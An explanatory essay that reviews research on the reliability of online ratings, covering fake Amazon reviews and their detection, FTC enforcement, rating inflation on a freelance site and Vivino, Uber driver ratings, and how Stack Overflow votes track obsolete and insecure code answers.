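A more basic problem is that nobody tested these products in a laboratory. The researchers inferred quality from later, presumably honest, reviews. But fake ratings raise buyers' expectations, which affects those reviews too, and some buyers may give one star to bring the average down. After the campaigns, the products' new ratings averaged 4.1 stars, slightly below the 4.2 displayed for competing products, though an average of recent ratings is not strictly comparable with a displayed one.

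He et al. acknowledge that ratings are an imperfect guide to consumers' welfare. They argue that even if the one-star reviews are partly an attempt to correct the average, buyers lose out because the fake reviews led them to pay too much or pass over something better. This is a good argument that the campaigns misled people, but weaker evidence that the products were worse than their competitors. Showing that would require an independent test of both.

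### Hotels, restaurants and rivals

Earlier researchers had to infer cheating indirectly. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotels' ratings on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, with the same hotels' ratings on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post. A hotel's quality is the same on both sites, so unusually favourable TripAdvisor ratings compared with its Expedia ratings suggest that someone is faking them. According to He and colleagues' summary, independent hotels whose owners have only one property gain the most from cheating, and the differences between the sites were consistent with this.

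In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as a proxy for fake reviews. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or had more close competitors. This evidence depends on the filter's accuracy. If the software wrongly filters out honest reviews of independent restaurants more often than those of chains, independent restaurants will look more dishonest than they are.

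In all three studies, the suspected cheats tended to be small or little-known businesses. This makes sense: reviews matter less to a large chain because travellers already know roughly what to expect from it. Suspected cheats had low ratings on Yelp but slightly high ones on Amazon. Perhaps the Amazon sellers were reacting to falling sales rather than to bad reviews, or their ratings already included some paid reviews.

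Both earlier studies also dealt with fake negative reviews of competitors, which cost almost nothing on a site where anyone can post. He and colleagues think these are unlikely in the market they studied, because a seller would have to pay full price for a rival's product to get a verified review, and the rival's lost customers might go to any of a dozen other sellers.

### Rewarding and choosing genuine buyers

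Some rewarded reviews are honest. A seller may offer a free or discounted product in exchange for a review, good or bad, and the reviewer typically discloses the offer. Amazon has run such schemes itself, including Vine. In the terms used by He and colleagues, these reviews are incentivised, while a review is fake if the refund depends on giving five stars. Many people who wrote fake reviews had never used the product or even opened the box. Incentivised reviews may still be too generous, since people tend to be grateful for free things, but they can include real information about the product.

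A seller can also raise its rating without paying for reviews or faking them, by asking only satisfied customers to post one. Suppose that 80 of 100 buyers would give a product five stars and the other 20 would give it two, for an average of 4.4. If 5% of each group post a review without prompting, the displayed average will be about 4.4. If the seller emails only the satisfied buyers and 20% of them post a review, while 5% of the others still do, the product will have sixteen five-star reviews and one two-star review, for an average of 4.8. The average rises because of who was asked, not because reviewers lowered their standards. Every reviewer bought the product and gave an honest opinion, so a search for fake reviews would not detect the bias.

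### Finding the cheats

Amazon eventually deleted an average of 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers the researchers saw recruiting reviewers, compared with 23% for other products. The deletions took more than 100 days on average, and half took longer than 53 days, by which time most campaigns had ended. The researchers did not see Amazon ban sellers or lower their products in search results as punishment.

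The reviews Amazon deleted were longer than those that remained and had nearly twice as many photos, and 98% were verified purchases, compared with 96% of the remaining reviews. If Amazon mostly deleted the right ones, then length, photos and verified purchases are poor evidence that a review is honest, because sellers specifically ask for them.

In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck explains that programs that examine the text of reviews don't work well because the writers are paid to sound authentic. Hollenbeck and colleagues looked instead at which products share reviewers. Sellers have to buy their reviews from a fairly small number of people, so the same names appear on products that otherwise have little in common.

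A hypothetical example shows why this works. If two products each have 50 reviewers drawn at random from a million people, the expected number of shared reviewers is 50 × 50 / 1,000,000, or 0.0025. If both sellers recruit from the same 5,000 people, it is 0.5, which is 200 times higher. One shared reviewer could be a coincidence, but a group of products that repeatedly share reviewers is very suspicious. The researchers knew from Facebook which products had bought reviews, so they could test their method, and it identified those products with high accuracy.

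A seller could avoid detection only by recruiting from a much larger pool or using each reviewer less often. Shoppers can't see the network, so Hollenbeck recommends that they ignore five-star reviews and read the most recent reviews, because complaints usually appear after the fake praise.

### Reviews written by language models

A language model can produce a fluent review in seconds, which should make detection from the text even harder. Sellers in the Facebook groups paid real American customers partly because Amazon was more likely to catch bots and cheap foreign workers with limited English. Language models can write fluent English, but they don't supply an account with a history of reviews or a verified purchase. Writing was also a small part of the cost in the earlier example, where nearly all of the $19.40 went on the product, taxes and fees. Language models are likely to make a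 bigger difference on sites where anyone can post without buying anything. Network detection should work as well as before if sellers keep using the same accounts.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the AI writing service Rytr of enabling subscribers to generate false reviews. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. Mondaq reports that the FTC later reversed the order, deciding that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. According to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025), the agency announced the reversal on December 22, 2025, the same day it announced warnings to ten other companies over possible fake reviews. It is still illegal for a business to post an invented review, whether a person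 or a model wrote it.

### Enforcing the law

The FTC's rule on reviews took effect in October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six prohibited practices: fake reviews, rewards for a particular opinion, insiders' reviews that don't disclose the connection, supposedly independent review sites that the seller controls, suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers or likes. Offering a discount for a five-star review is therefore illegal even if the buyer loves the product. The list does not include inviting only satisfied customers to write reviews, but the FTC can also act under its older, general ban on deceptive practices.

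For more than a year, there was little visible enforcement of the FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule. In December 2025, the FTC warned ten companies but did not name them, Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) says the letters mentioned conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

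In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sells supplements that it claimed would make children and teenagers taller. The agency alleged that employees had posed as customers to write several thousand five-star reviews on TruHeight's website, and that the company had offered free and discounted products for five-star reviews. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend part of it once TruHeight and its two principals pay $750,000, because they can't afford the full amount. The order also bars them from using fake reviews or paying for reviews that express a particular opinion.

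In May the federal government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company posed as thousands of local repair firms, many with invented five-star reviews. One of these firms, an electrician with 37 reviews and an average of 4.1 stars, used the address of a wine bar. At least two of its reviews used photos of real people under false names. If the allegations are true, the firm didn't exist, so its ratings couldn't reflect its quality.

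The largest recent payment is the $100 million that the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay to settle FTC allegations about hidden negative reviews, shipping times and cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The settlement would prohibit Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account. The settlement was still only proposed in early December (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*).

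Breaking the FTC's rule can cost up to $53,088 per violation. In the earlier example, a fake review that brought in five extra sales would earn the seller about $21, so even a 1-in-2,500 chance of the maximum penalty would wipe out the expected profit. But the sellers are hard to reach. When He and colleagues looked for trademark records, they found them for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products had sellers in China, where an American agency would struggle to collect a fine.

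Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive, and has required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep them out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In June 2025, to settle an investigation under older consumer law, Amazon promised the authority that it would improve its detection of fake reviews and punish sellers who use them to boost their ratings, including by banning those sellers. The researchers had not seen Amazon use these sanctions in 2020.

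## Rising scores in an online labour market and on Vivino

Honest raters can also push scores up by giving more stars than they once did for the same experience. Very high scores don't prove that this has happened, because nobody knows what the distribution of scores ought to look like. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, report that the median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback, and that a seller with 98.21% is only at the tenth percentile. Perhaps most eBay sellers do send what they promised, and the bad ones have left. Passengers gave five stars to nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, cite a study in which almost 95% of Airbnb properties had 4.5 or 5 stars.

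A change over time is easier to interpret. If scores rise, raters have become more satisfied, or their standards have fallen, or both. A second measure of satisfaction that is less prone to inflation can help separate the two.

### Five stars become normal

Filippas and colleagues studied a large website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a job ends, the employer rates the worker from one to five on six qualities, including skills, communication and keeping to the schedule, and the site combines these into one score. About 82% of eligible employers left feedback, so missing ratings are less of a problem than on most sites. The worker also rates the employer, and neither sees the other's rating before leaving their own, so neither can retaliate with a bad rating.

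At the start of the data, 33% of jobs earned a perfect five stars, and by the end 85% did. In the paper's introduction, these figures are shares of workers, and the rise took six years. In the main text, they are shares of completed contracts at the start and end of a sample that runs from 2007 to 2016, so the rise may have taken longer. Janssen and Ribar quote the same percentages and the same six years from the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2022.

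The average score rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with almost half of the increase coming in 2007. The share of jobs that got fewer than three stars fell from nearly 30% to almost none. Average scores also rose in all four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data: a competing labour site, a home-rental site, a site for renting out durable goods and a site for local services.

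Scores may have risen because workers became more skilled or because the site became better at matching them with employers.

### What employers said in private

In April 2013 the site also began asking employers, for each job, whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answer to the worker or to other employers. The table compares these private answers with the public star ratings the same employers gave for the same jobs.

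| Would you hire this person again? | Share of employers | Publicly gave four stars or more | Publicly gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

Of the employers who would definitely not rehire a worker, 28.4% still gave that worker four stars or more in public. Happy employers essentially never left bad public scores. One passage of the paper gives 28.4% as the share who left *more than* four stars, but the paper's chart puts that share at 23.9%. A revised version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), has the same figures and repeats the error.

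The table shows that some employers were kinder in public than in private, but not whether they were becoming kinder. To test this, Filippas and colleagues used a later version of the private question, which from June 2014 asked for a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly. Relative to their starting points, the two averages ended 3.5 percentage points apart. Both scores came from the same employers and described the same jobs, so better workers or better matching can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. The researchers also checked whether employers had become stricter in private and concluded that they had not.

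This is good evidence of inflation, but it covers only nine months, long after most of the increase had taken place.

### Scores predicted from the written reviews

Employers had left written comments since the site's early days, so the researchers could go back further. They trained a program on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter of their data to predict the number of stars from the words, then ran it on every later review. Its predictions estimate the score each comment would have earned under the early standards.

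The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the predicted average rose only to 4.25. The part of the increase that the words don't explain is therefore

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

When the program learned from a larger set of 10,555 reviews, written later, the share fell to 57%.

In a simpler check that needed no prediction, the researchers compared the star ratings given with 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, one from 2008 and one from 2015. The later sentence came with 0.11 more stars on average, about half of the total rise between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

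Language can inflate too. If people now call work "great" that they would once have called "good", the program will count some of the inflation as satisfaction, and inflation's true share will be higher than 68%. Filippas and colleagues emphasise this and call their estimate a lower bound.

The method may also err in the other direction, by overstating inflation. Short comments are vague about how people felt, and a program trained on them makes predictions close to the old average, so it may detect only part of a real improvement. If it detected half, the predicted rise of 0.29 stars would represent a real rise in satisfaction of 0.58, and inflation would account for 36% of the increase in scores. The comparison of identical sentences has the same weakness, because if employers in general had become happier, those who wrote "good job" in 2015 would probably have been a little happier than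 those who wrote it in 2008.

Inflation clearly occurred, but its exact share of the increase is less certain than these percentages imply. In the abstract of the published article, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) attribute "much of" the increase to inflation.

### Why raters become more generous

Filippas and colleagues think that inflation begins with the harm a bad score does to a worker, part of which comes back to the employer who gave it. A bad score can do harm because a worker on a labour site may have only a few ratings, and employers can easily hire someone else. The worker can respond by complaining, criticising the employer elsewhere or refusing to help with the next project, and the employer may also feel guilty. Giving a higher score is an easy way to avoid this. In a survey by the site, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

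This explains why scores are too high, but not why they keep rising. For that to happen, a particular score has to become harder to give. The researchers suggest that it does, because what counts as a bad score depends on what everyone else is getting. Four stars was a favourable score in early 2007, when the average was 3.74, but by 2016 the average was 4.85 and four stars could lose a worker a job. A mildly disappointed employer who would once have given four stars now had a reason to give five, which pushed the average up again.

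Their formal model is simpler, with only good and bad scores, and it differs in one important respect. Suppose that half of the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%, and that a successful job is worth $100. If every employer rates honestly, the next employer will expect work worth $68 from someone with a good score and $32 from someone with a bad one, so a bad score costs the worker $36. If nearly everyone gives good scores regardless of how the job went, employers learn almost nothing from a good score and expect about the average, $50. They still expect $32 from someone with a bad score, because no one gives one dishonestly, so the penalty falls to about $18.

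Each employer in the model weighs the satisfaction of telling the truth against their share of that penalty. For example, an employer might value honesty at $5 and feel a quarter of the worker's loss. When everyone else is honest, a bad rating costs this employer $9, so they lie. When everyone else lies, it costs $4.50, so they tell the truth. The formal model therefore implies that employers are less inclined to lie when others lie more, which is the opposite of the verbal explanation.

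The equations don't establish the verbal explanation, though it may still be right, because a scale with only two scores can't show four stars turning from praise into criticism. An appendix to the 2020 revision explores how other assumptions would change the penalty.

### Publishing the private scores

In March 2015 the site announced that it would show future employers an average of each worker's private scores, which let the researchers test part of this explanation. The site updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score.

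If employers inflated scores only because they feared retaliation, the change should have made little difference. If they didn't want to damage a worker's prospects, private scores should have started to rise, because these now affected hiring.

The scores began to rise immediately. Scores predicted from the written comments barely changed, which suggests that employers were not suddenly getting better work. In the researchers' preferred analysis, which compares each employer's ratings before and after the announcement, the gap between actual and predicted scores widened by about 0.07 points on the ten-point scale and then by another 0.011 points a month. Filippas and colleagues calculated that at this rate the average would reach a perfect 10 in about seven years. The projection assumes a straight line based on little more than a year of data, and they acknowledge that growth would probably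 slow near the top, as it had for the public scores.

The test supports the idea that raters become more generous when their scores have consequences, but it is less clear that guilt is the reason. Workers now had a reason to ask employers for a good private score, and an employer who agreed might find it awkward to give a bad one. The site also made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose scores stayed private. The abstract of the published article mentions only a discussion of the likely causes.

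Still, other evidence suggests retaliation is a minor factor. Filippas and colleagues cite an experiment in which Airbnb revealed hosts' and guests' reviews at the same time, so that neither could punish the other for a bad one. The share of five-star ratings fell by only about 1.5 percentage points.

### Wine ratings on Vivino

Vivino is an app and website where people buy and review wine and rate it in steps of half a star. Janssen and Ribar analysed about 5.45 million English-language reviews by more than 950,000 people. As in the labour-market study, they used a program to predict the stars from the text. They trained theirs on reviews from all years, without the dates, so if standards had changed, the actual scores should have drifted away from the predictions.

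The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the predicted average rose only from 3.76 to 3.77. Scores from a separate program that measured how positive the language was also showed no upward trend. People gave wines more stars but described them in much the same way. Predictions that stay too close to the average are less of a concern here than in the labour market, because they would understate a real improvement but not hide it completely.

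Janssen and Ribar had expected experts to resist inflation because experts have followers who might notice a change in standards. In the introduction, they report that experts' ratings rose more than everyone else's, by 0.20 stars against 0.15, when experts are defined by how many comments their reviews attract. Under the paper's main definition, which uses follower counts, experts' ratings rose by 0.22 stars and other people's by 0.25, and Janssen and Ribar conclude that the two groups were equally susceptible. *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews*, a statement from Janssen's research institute, ZEW, also calls experts' ratings "just as inflationary".

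The term "expert" is used loosely here, since users needed only about five followers to qualify and few of them resembled professional wine critics. Their star ratings did match their written reviews more closely than other users' did, perhaps because they wrote about acid and tannin where others called a wine "smooth".

The way the reviews were collected could have exaggerated the rise. Janssen and Ribar collected at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine. For a popular wine, all of these might date from 2019 or 2020, while for an obscure one they could go back to 2014. The data therefore include relatively few early reviews of popular wines, which tend to get higher ratings on Vivino. But drinkers did not describe the later wines more warmly, as they presumably would have if they had liked them much more.

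Star ratings rose relative to what the same people wrote in their reviews. The results can't show whether the wine itself changed, because written reviews, like star ratings, record approval, and nobody in the study tested the wine.

### Can guilt explain higher scores for a bottle?

In 2019 Filippas and colleagues predicted that product ratings would not inflate at all, because a product such as wine can't complain about a bad rating and its maker will rarely know who gave it. They pointed out that average product ratings have sometimes fallen over time. In their 2020 revision, they predicted more cautiously that inflation would be "less acute" where giving a bad rating has few consequences for the rater.

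Vivino contradicts the first prediction and fits the second. Its average rose by about 0.03 stars a year. The labour site's average rose roughly twice as fast, by about 0.07 stars a year after the initial jump in 2007, and ended much closer to the maximum. However, if harm to the worker were the main cause of inflation, one might expect a bigger difference between ratings of workers and ratings of wine.

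Some Vivino users may think of the family that owns the vineyard when they rate a wine. People seem to rate differently when a business becomes more personal. Filippas and colleagues cite a study by Proserpio and Zervas, who found that hotels received fewer negative reviews after they began replying to them, although the hotels had not improved. Guests may have been embarrassed to criticize the hotels, or unhappy guests may have stopped posting short complaints that they would have found hard to defend.

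Vivino's scores more likely rise because people learn from each other what a normal score is. Someone who thinks a wine is a little better than average will probably give it a little more than the average score they see. If enough people do this, the average rises, and so does the next person's idea of a normal score. This is the second half of the explanation that Filippas and colleagues proposed, and it doesn't require raters to feel guilty.

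Janssen and Ribar's *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of how reviewers on one platform changed over time, provides some support for this. Newcomers who had not yet picked up the community's habits were less likely to inflate their ratings. The study also tested for signs of imitation. After an expert rated a wine, the next rating was identical 40.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% after a non-expert. People may copy experts, or experts may choose more common scores or review wines on which people agree. Janssen and Ribar leave the question to future research.

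### Ratings and driving on Uber

In the labour market and on Vivino, researchers could compare ratings only with other opinions. A better comparison is possible at Uber because sensors in the driver's phone record how the car moves. In *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2024) used this telemetry to measure driving quality independently of passengers' opinions. Chandar worked for Uber when the study began.

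According to Janssen and Ribar's summary, passengers preferred rides with gentler acceleration and braking, and rated drivers accordingly. This is plausible because passengers can feel hard braking. The ratings therefore contained some information about driving, even though almost nine in ten were perfect.

The ratings also affected how people drove. Athey and colleagues found that drivers improved after Uber warned them that their ratings were low. In a randomised experiment in the same study, drivers could see sensor data on their own past driving. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* reports that these drivers improved more than a control group, and that the worst 10% improved the most. The experiment is evidence for the value of sensor data rather than of star ratings.

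The researchers also compared UberX drivers with licensed taxi drivers who took bookings through the same app. Taxi drivers had gone through a stricter licensing process, but their ratings didn't lead to warnings or put them at risk of removal. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, an early draft by Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), concluded that UberX drivers provided better quality. By 2024 the researchers had concluded that the two groups drove comparably. That is still a respectable result for a system that relies on ratings, incentives and reminders instead of strict screening, but the comparison can't show how much the ratings contributed.

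### What inflated scores can still reveal

Rising scores make good workers harder to tell from bad ones because ratings can't go above five stars, so more of them tie there. Without that limit, raising every rating by half a star would leave the differences between workers unchanged. When 33% of jobs on the labour site earned five stars, two jobs picked at random both had five stars 11% of the time. When 85% of jobs did, that figure was 72%. If a tie counts as half an agreement, the agreement rate for single ratings can then be no higher than about 64%, down from about 95%, even if the stars put every other pair in the right order.

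A less than perfect score, on the other hand, becomes very informative. Judging by the private answers on the labour site, about 5% of employers who gave more than 4.75 stars would probably or definitely not have rehired the worker, compared with about 57% of those who gave less. Roughly three quarters of the dissatisfied employers withheld the top score, so a reader who knows that top scores are the norm can learn a lot from a 4.5.

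Many ratings together reveal more. If one worker disappoints 5% of employers and another disappoints 40%, and employers rate as they did on this site, the better worker will get a top score on about 22 of 25 jobs and the worse one on about 16. A newcomer with three perfect scores is much harder to judge. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a model based on eBay data and a survey. After 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings were biased.

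Comparisons across years are the least reliable. An average score of 4.5 on the labour site was well above the mean in early 2007 but well below it in 2016. A lifetime average includes ratings from when scores were lower, so it can make a veteran look worse than a newcomer who does equally good work. The site displayed the score from the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score, which reduced this problem but left fewer ratings to average.

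## Stack Overflow votes and the correctness of answers

The correctness of a programming answer is easier to check than the quality of a wine, because the code runs or fails and an expert can search it for security holes. A correct answer can become wrong when the software it describes changes, but it keeps the votes it has already received. Those votes also matter outside Stack Overflow because some AI developers have trained reward models on them.

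### Votes, reputation and the checkmark

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) describes how voting worked on Stack Overflow at the time of the study. Each upvote on an answer earned its author 10 reputation points. Users needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, so more people could upvote an answer than downvote it. Users with at least 20,000 points counted as "trusted" and could edit or delete other people's posts. A user could reach that total with ten upvotes on each of 200 answers. Points from all topics went into a single total, so someone who earned them by explaining Android menus looked just as authoritative when answering a question about encryption.

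An accepted answer earned its author another 15 points, according to *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto, 2017). Only the asker can accept an answer, and only one per question. Moderators can't overrule the choice. For years the site also pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page, even when other answers had more votes, so later visitors first saw an answer chosen by one person who had needed help with the subject.

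Speed matters as well as quality. Matthews (2014), in *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, found that an answer's timing was a strong predictor of acceptance.

### Answers that go out of date

In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for answers that users had called out of date. They searched the site's data up to August 2017 for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They dropped cases where the question or an answer used the same word, because the whole discussion might then be about obsolete software. This left 52,177 answer threads.

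The researchers checked 669 of the answers against documentation and other sources and found that 167 were not obsolete, so the filter's accuracy was 75%. Some commenters had used "obsolete" to describe something else, while others were only asking whether the answer was out of date or predicting that it soon would be.

In 58.4% of the threads, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already obsolete when it was posted. This percentage includes false alarms. If they make up a quarter of the threads, the first-day share among truly obsolete answers could be as low as 45% (if every false alarm came on the first day) or as high as 78% (if none did). Comments are also more likely on the first day, when the asker and rival answerers are watching, whereas an answer that goes out of date five years later may have no expert reader who bothers to comment.

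Users usually didn't fix obsolete answers, even after someone had pointed out the problem. Zhang and colleagues read 669 obsolete answers and found that users had updated 20.5% of them and posted a new answer for 6.3%. These responses took 118 days on average.

Accepted answers made up 44.1% of the 52,177, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had later moved the checkmark to another answer. That is surprising, and the site's records may not capture every switch. After the comment, someone edited 30.7% of the accepted answers, compared with 24.8% of the others, though not always to bring them up to date.

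Most of these answers became obsolete because a programming language or a library (a package of ready-made code) had changed, and 63.8% still worked for people using older versions. Someone who upvoted such an answer in 2010 was right to do so, and a programmer maintaining an old system may still need it.

One of the researchers' checks used a public list instead of comments. The internet's technical standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, and the list records which ones newer documents have replaced. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, half (10,793) mentioned one that had since become obsolete, and users had updated only 611 of those, or 5.7%. Few people seem to have gone back to check these answers, though many may still be usable because a new standard often keeps much of the old one.

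The study can't show how common obsolete answers are. Commenters had flagged only 0.36% of answers as obsolete even for Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers, which had the highest rate of any topic. The true share is probably much higher. In a small survey by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 56% of 89 visitors to the site said they never reported problems with copied code on the original post.

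Zhang and colleagues did not compare the scores of obsolete answers with those of current ones, so their results cannot show whether votes predict obsolescence. The figure of 44.1% has the same limitation. It would be evidence against acceptance as a sign of quality only if askers had accepted a smaller share of comparable current answers.

Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also surveyed 201 answerers with high reputations. Among those who had heard from other users that their code was outdated, more than half said they frequently fixed it, and about 19% said they rarely or never did. This is a much better record than the 20.5% that Zhang and colleagues observed. But the survey covered prominent users who were willing to reply to an email, and many old answers belong to people who have left the site or changed fields. Respondents may also remember fixing their code more often than they did.

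Vote totals are slow to reflect that an answer has become outdated, because votes never expire. Suppose an answer collected 400 votes while it was correct and still gains 10 a year from people who don't realize it is outdated. A new, correct answer that gains 40 votes a year would need more than 13 years to overtake it.

### Upvotes for insecure code

Chen and colleagues compared votes with an independent measure, the security of the code. They began with 23,224 answers that seemed to use Java's security features. These were too many to read, so they used a program to find code that appeared more than once in similar form, and labelled those 8,690 snippets by hand. They labelled a snippet insecure if it broke any rule on a list, for example by relying on MD5, a broken method of fingerprinting data, or by accepting every website's security certificate without checking it. They labelled it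 secure if it used a security feature and broke no rule. They counted an answer as insecure if it contained at least one insecure snippet.

Of the 1,429 answers that contained security code, 644 (45%) were insecure. The worst topic was SSL/TLS, the technology that protects web connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers | Chance that the insecure one of a random pair is higher |
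|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 | about 50% |
| Average views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 | 55% |
| Average number of comments | 2 | 3 | 53.5% |
| Author's average reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 | 46.5% |

The last column shows the study's statistics as the same kind of probability as the agreement rate. For views, comments and reputation, Chen and colleagues report Cliff's delta, which is the chance that the insecure answer is higher minus the chance that it is lower. The probability is then (1 + delta)/2. For scores, they report only a significance test, with a p-value of 0.97. With groups of this size, that puts the probability almost exactly at 50%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

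Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers was therefore no better than a coin toss for finding secure code. Amazon's star ratings were slightly more reliable, as the higher-rated of two products tested better 57% of the time.

A few extremely popular answers can explain why the average score of the insecure answers was nearly three times as high. If 95 of 100 answers have a score of 4 and the other five have a score of 200, the average is 13.8, although the typical answer has only 4. The averages therefore don't show that programmers generally prefer insecure code. But the few popular answers are also the ones most people read and copy, so they do a disproportionate amount of harm.

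A score also depends on how many people open the page. The insecure answers were on pages with about twice as many views on average. If votes rise in proportion to views, the extra views alone would raise an average score of 5 to about 10. Chen and colleagues also compared answers from many different questions, whereas a reader usually chooses between answers to the same one. Comparing secure and insecure answers within each question would have matched that choice more closely and removed the difference in views.

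The researchers' main explanation for the popularity of insecure code is convincing. When an app can't connect to a server because the certificate check fails, the quickest solution is to turn off the check. The error disappears and the asker is grateful, but an attacker can now impersonate the server. A secure fix takes more code and understanding. Programmers learn whether code runs by using it, as with an experience good, but its security is closer to a credence attribute because an unprotected app works normally until someone attacks it.

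The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets came from 32 answers about such connections. Askers had accepted 13 of these answers. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, and six more had a comment about the weakness. The remaining 25 gave no indication of a problem.

The labels cover only Java and a fixed list of rules, so some "secure" snippets may have other weaknesses. Selecting code that appeared more than once favoured popular pages. Chen and colleagues found that the answers they included tended to have more views than those they left out.

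### Did insecure answers have more time to collect votes?

Chen and colleagues suggest that insecure answers may have higher scores partly because they are older. Stack Overflow numbers its posts in order, so their data allow a rough test. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the secure one was newer about 53.5% of the time. Such a small difference in age could hardly triple a typical answer's score, and the typical insecure answer did not have a higher score than the typical secure one.

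Age might still explain the few very popular answers that pulled up the average. Raising the average of 644 answers from 5 to 14 takes about 5,800 extra votes. To account for the whole difference, the sample's 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 would each have needed about 340 extra votes. Some Stack Overflow answers do get that many, but it's unlikely that all 17 did. Comparing the scores of answers posted in the same year would show whether age explains the difference.

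Some of the early voters made no mistake by the standards of the time. According to Chen and colleagues, attacks made public in 2011 and 2012 showed that several methods in these answers were unsafe. Six of the 17 used MD5 and four used an old version of TLS. Another six accepted every certificate, which was never safe.

Later answerers had less excuse for giving insecure advice. The Flame malware exploited MD5's weakness in 2012, yet the number of answers recommending MD5 in the sample peaked in 2014. At least 41% of the sampled answers were insecure in every year from 2008 to 2017. That share should have fallen much further if most insecure answers came from the site's early days.

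### Accepted answers and a disputed detector

In Chen and colleagues' sample, acceptance was no better than votes at indicating whether an answer was secure. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones.

Hong and colleagues found a similar result with a much larger set of answers about C, C++ and Android. Their automatic detector, Dicos, flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others as insecure. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) reran the analysis on data from June 2022. Dicos now flagged 7.72% of accepted answers and 6.61% of the others, which would mean that accepted answers had become slightly more likely to be insecure than the rest. There are several reasons to distrust this comparison.

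Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, Dicos compares the first version of an answer with the latest. It checks for changes in calls to security-sensitive functions, in security-related words, and in the order in which the program's steps run, and flags the answer if it finds at least two of these three kinds of change. It therefore can't assess an answer that nobody has edited, and only 37% of the answers in the new data had more than one version. Accepted answers may also get more edits, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' data, so Dicos could flag them more often even if they were as safe as other answers.

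Most of the flags were also wrong. Two researchers checked flagged answers by hand and found that only 11% were insecure, while Hong and colleagues had reported 91%. Nobody measured this share separately for accepted answers and the others. If it was 11% for both, the true rates of insecure answers among edited answers are about 0.85% for accepted answers and 0.73% for the others. If it was 11% for accepted answers and 13% for the others, the others have the higher rate.

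The percentages are also inconsistent. Jallow and Bugiel report that the detector flagged 2.9% of all the edited answers, but the rates for the two groups are 7.72% and 6.61%, and the combined rate must fall between them. An appendix gives the insecure shares as 92.83% and 93.7%. These may be the shares of *secure* answers, but then the insecure shares would be 7.17% and 6.3%, which don't match the main text. Jallow and Bugiel repeated the 7.72% and 6.61% in slides they presented in August 2025.

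Even the increase since the original study is doubtful. When the replication team ran Hong and colleagues' code on the older data, it flagged 26,550 answers instead of the published 12,458. They asked the original team about the difference and got no reply. The 26,550 answers are about 4% of the 668,520 edited answers in the original study, so the share flagged by the same code may have fallen from about 4% to 2.9%.

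The comparison is too weak to show that accepted answers are less secure. Chen and colleagues' nearly equal percentages are better evidence because they are based on hand labelling, though the sample was smaller.

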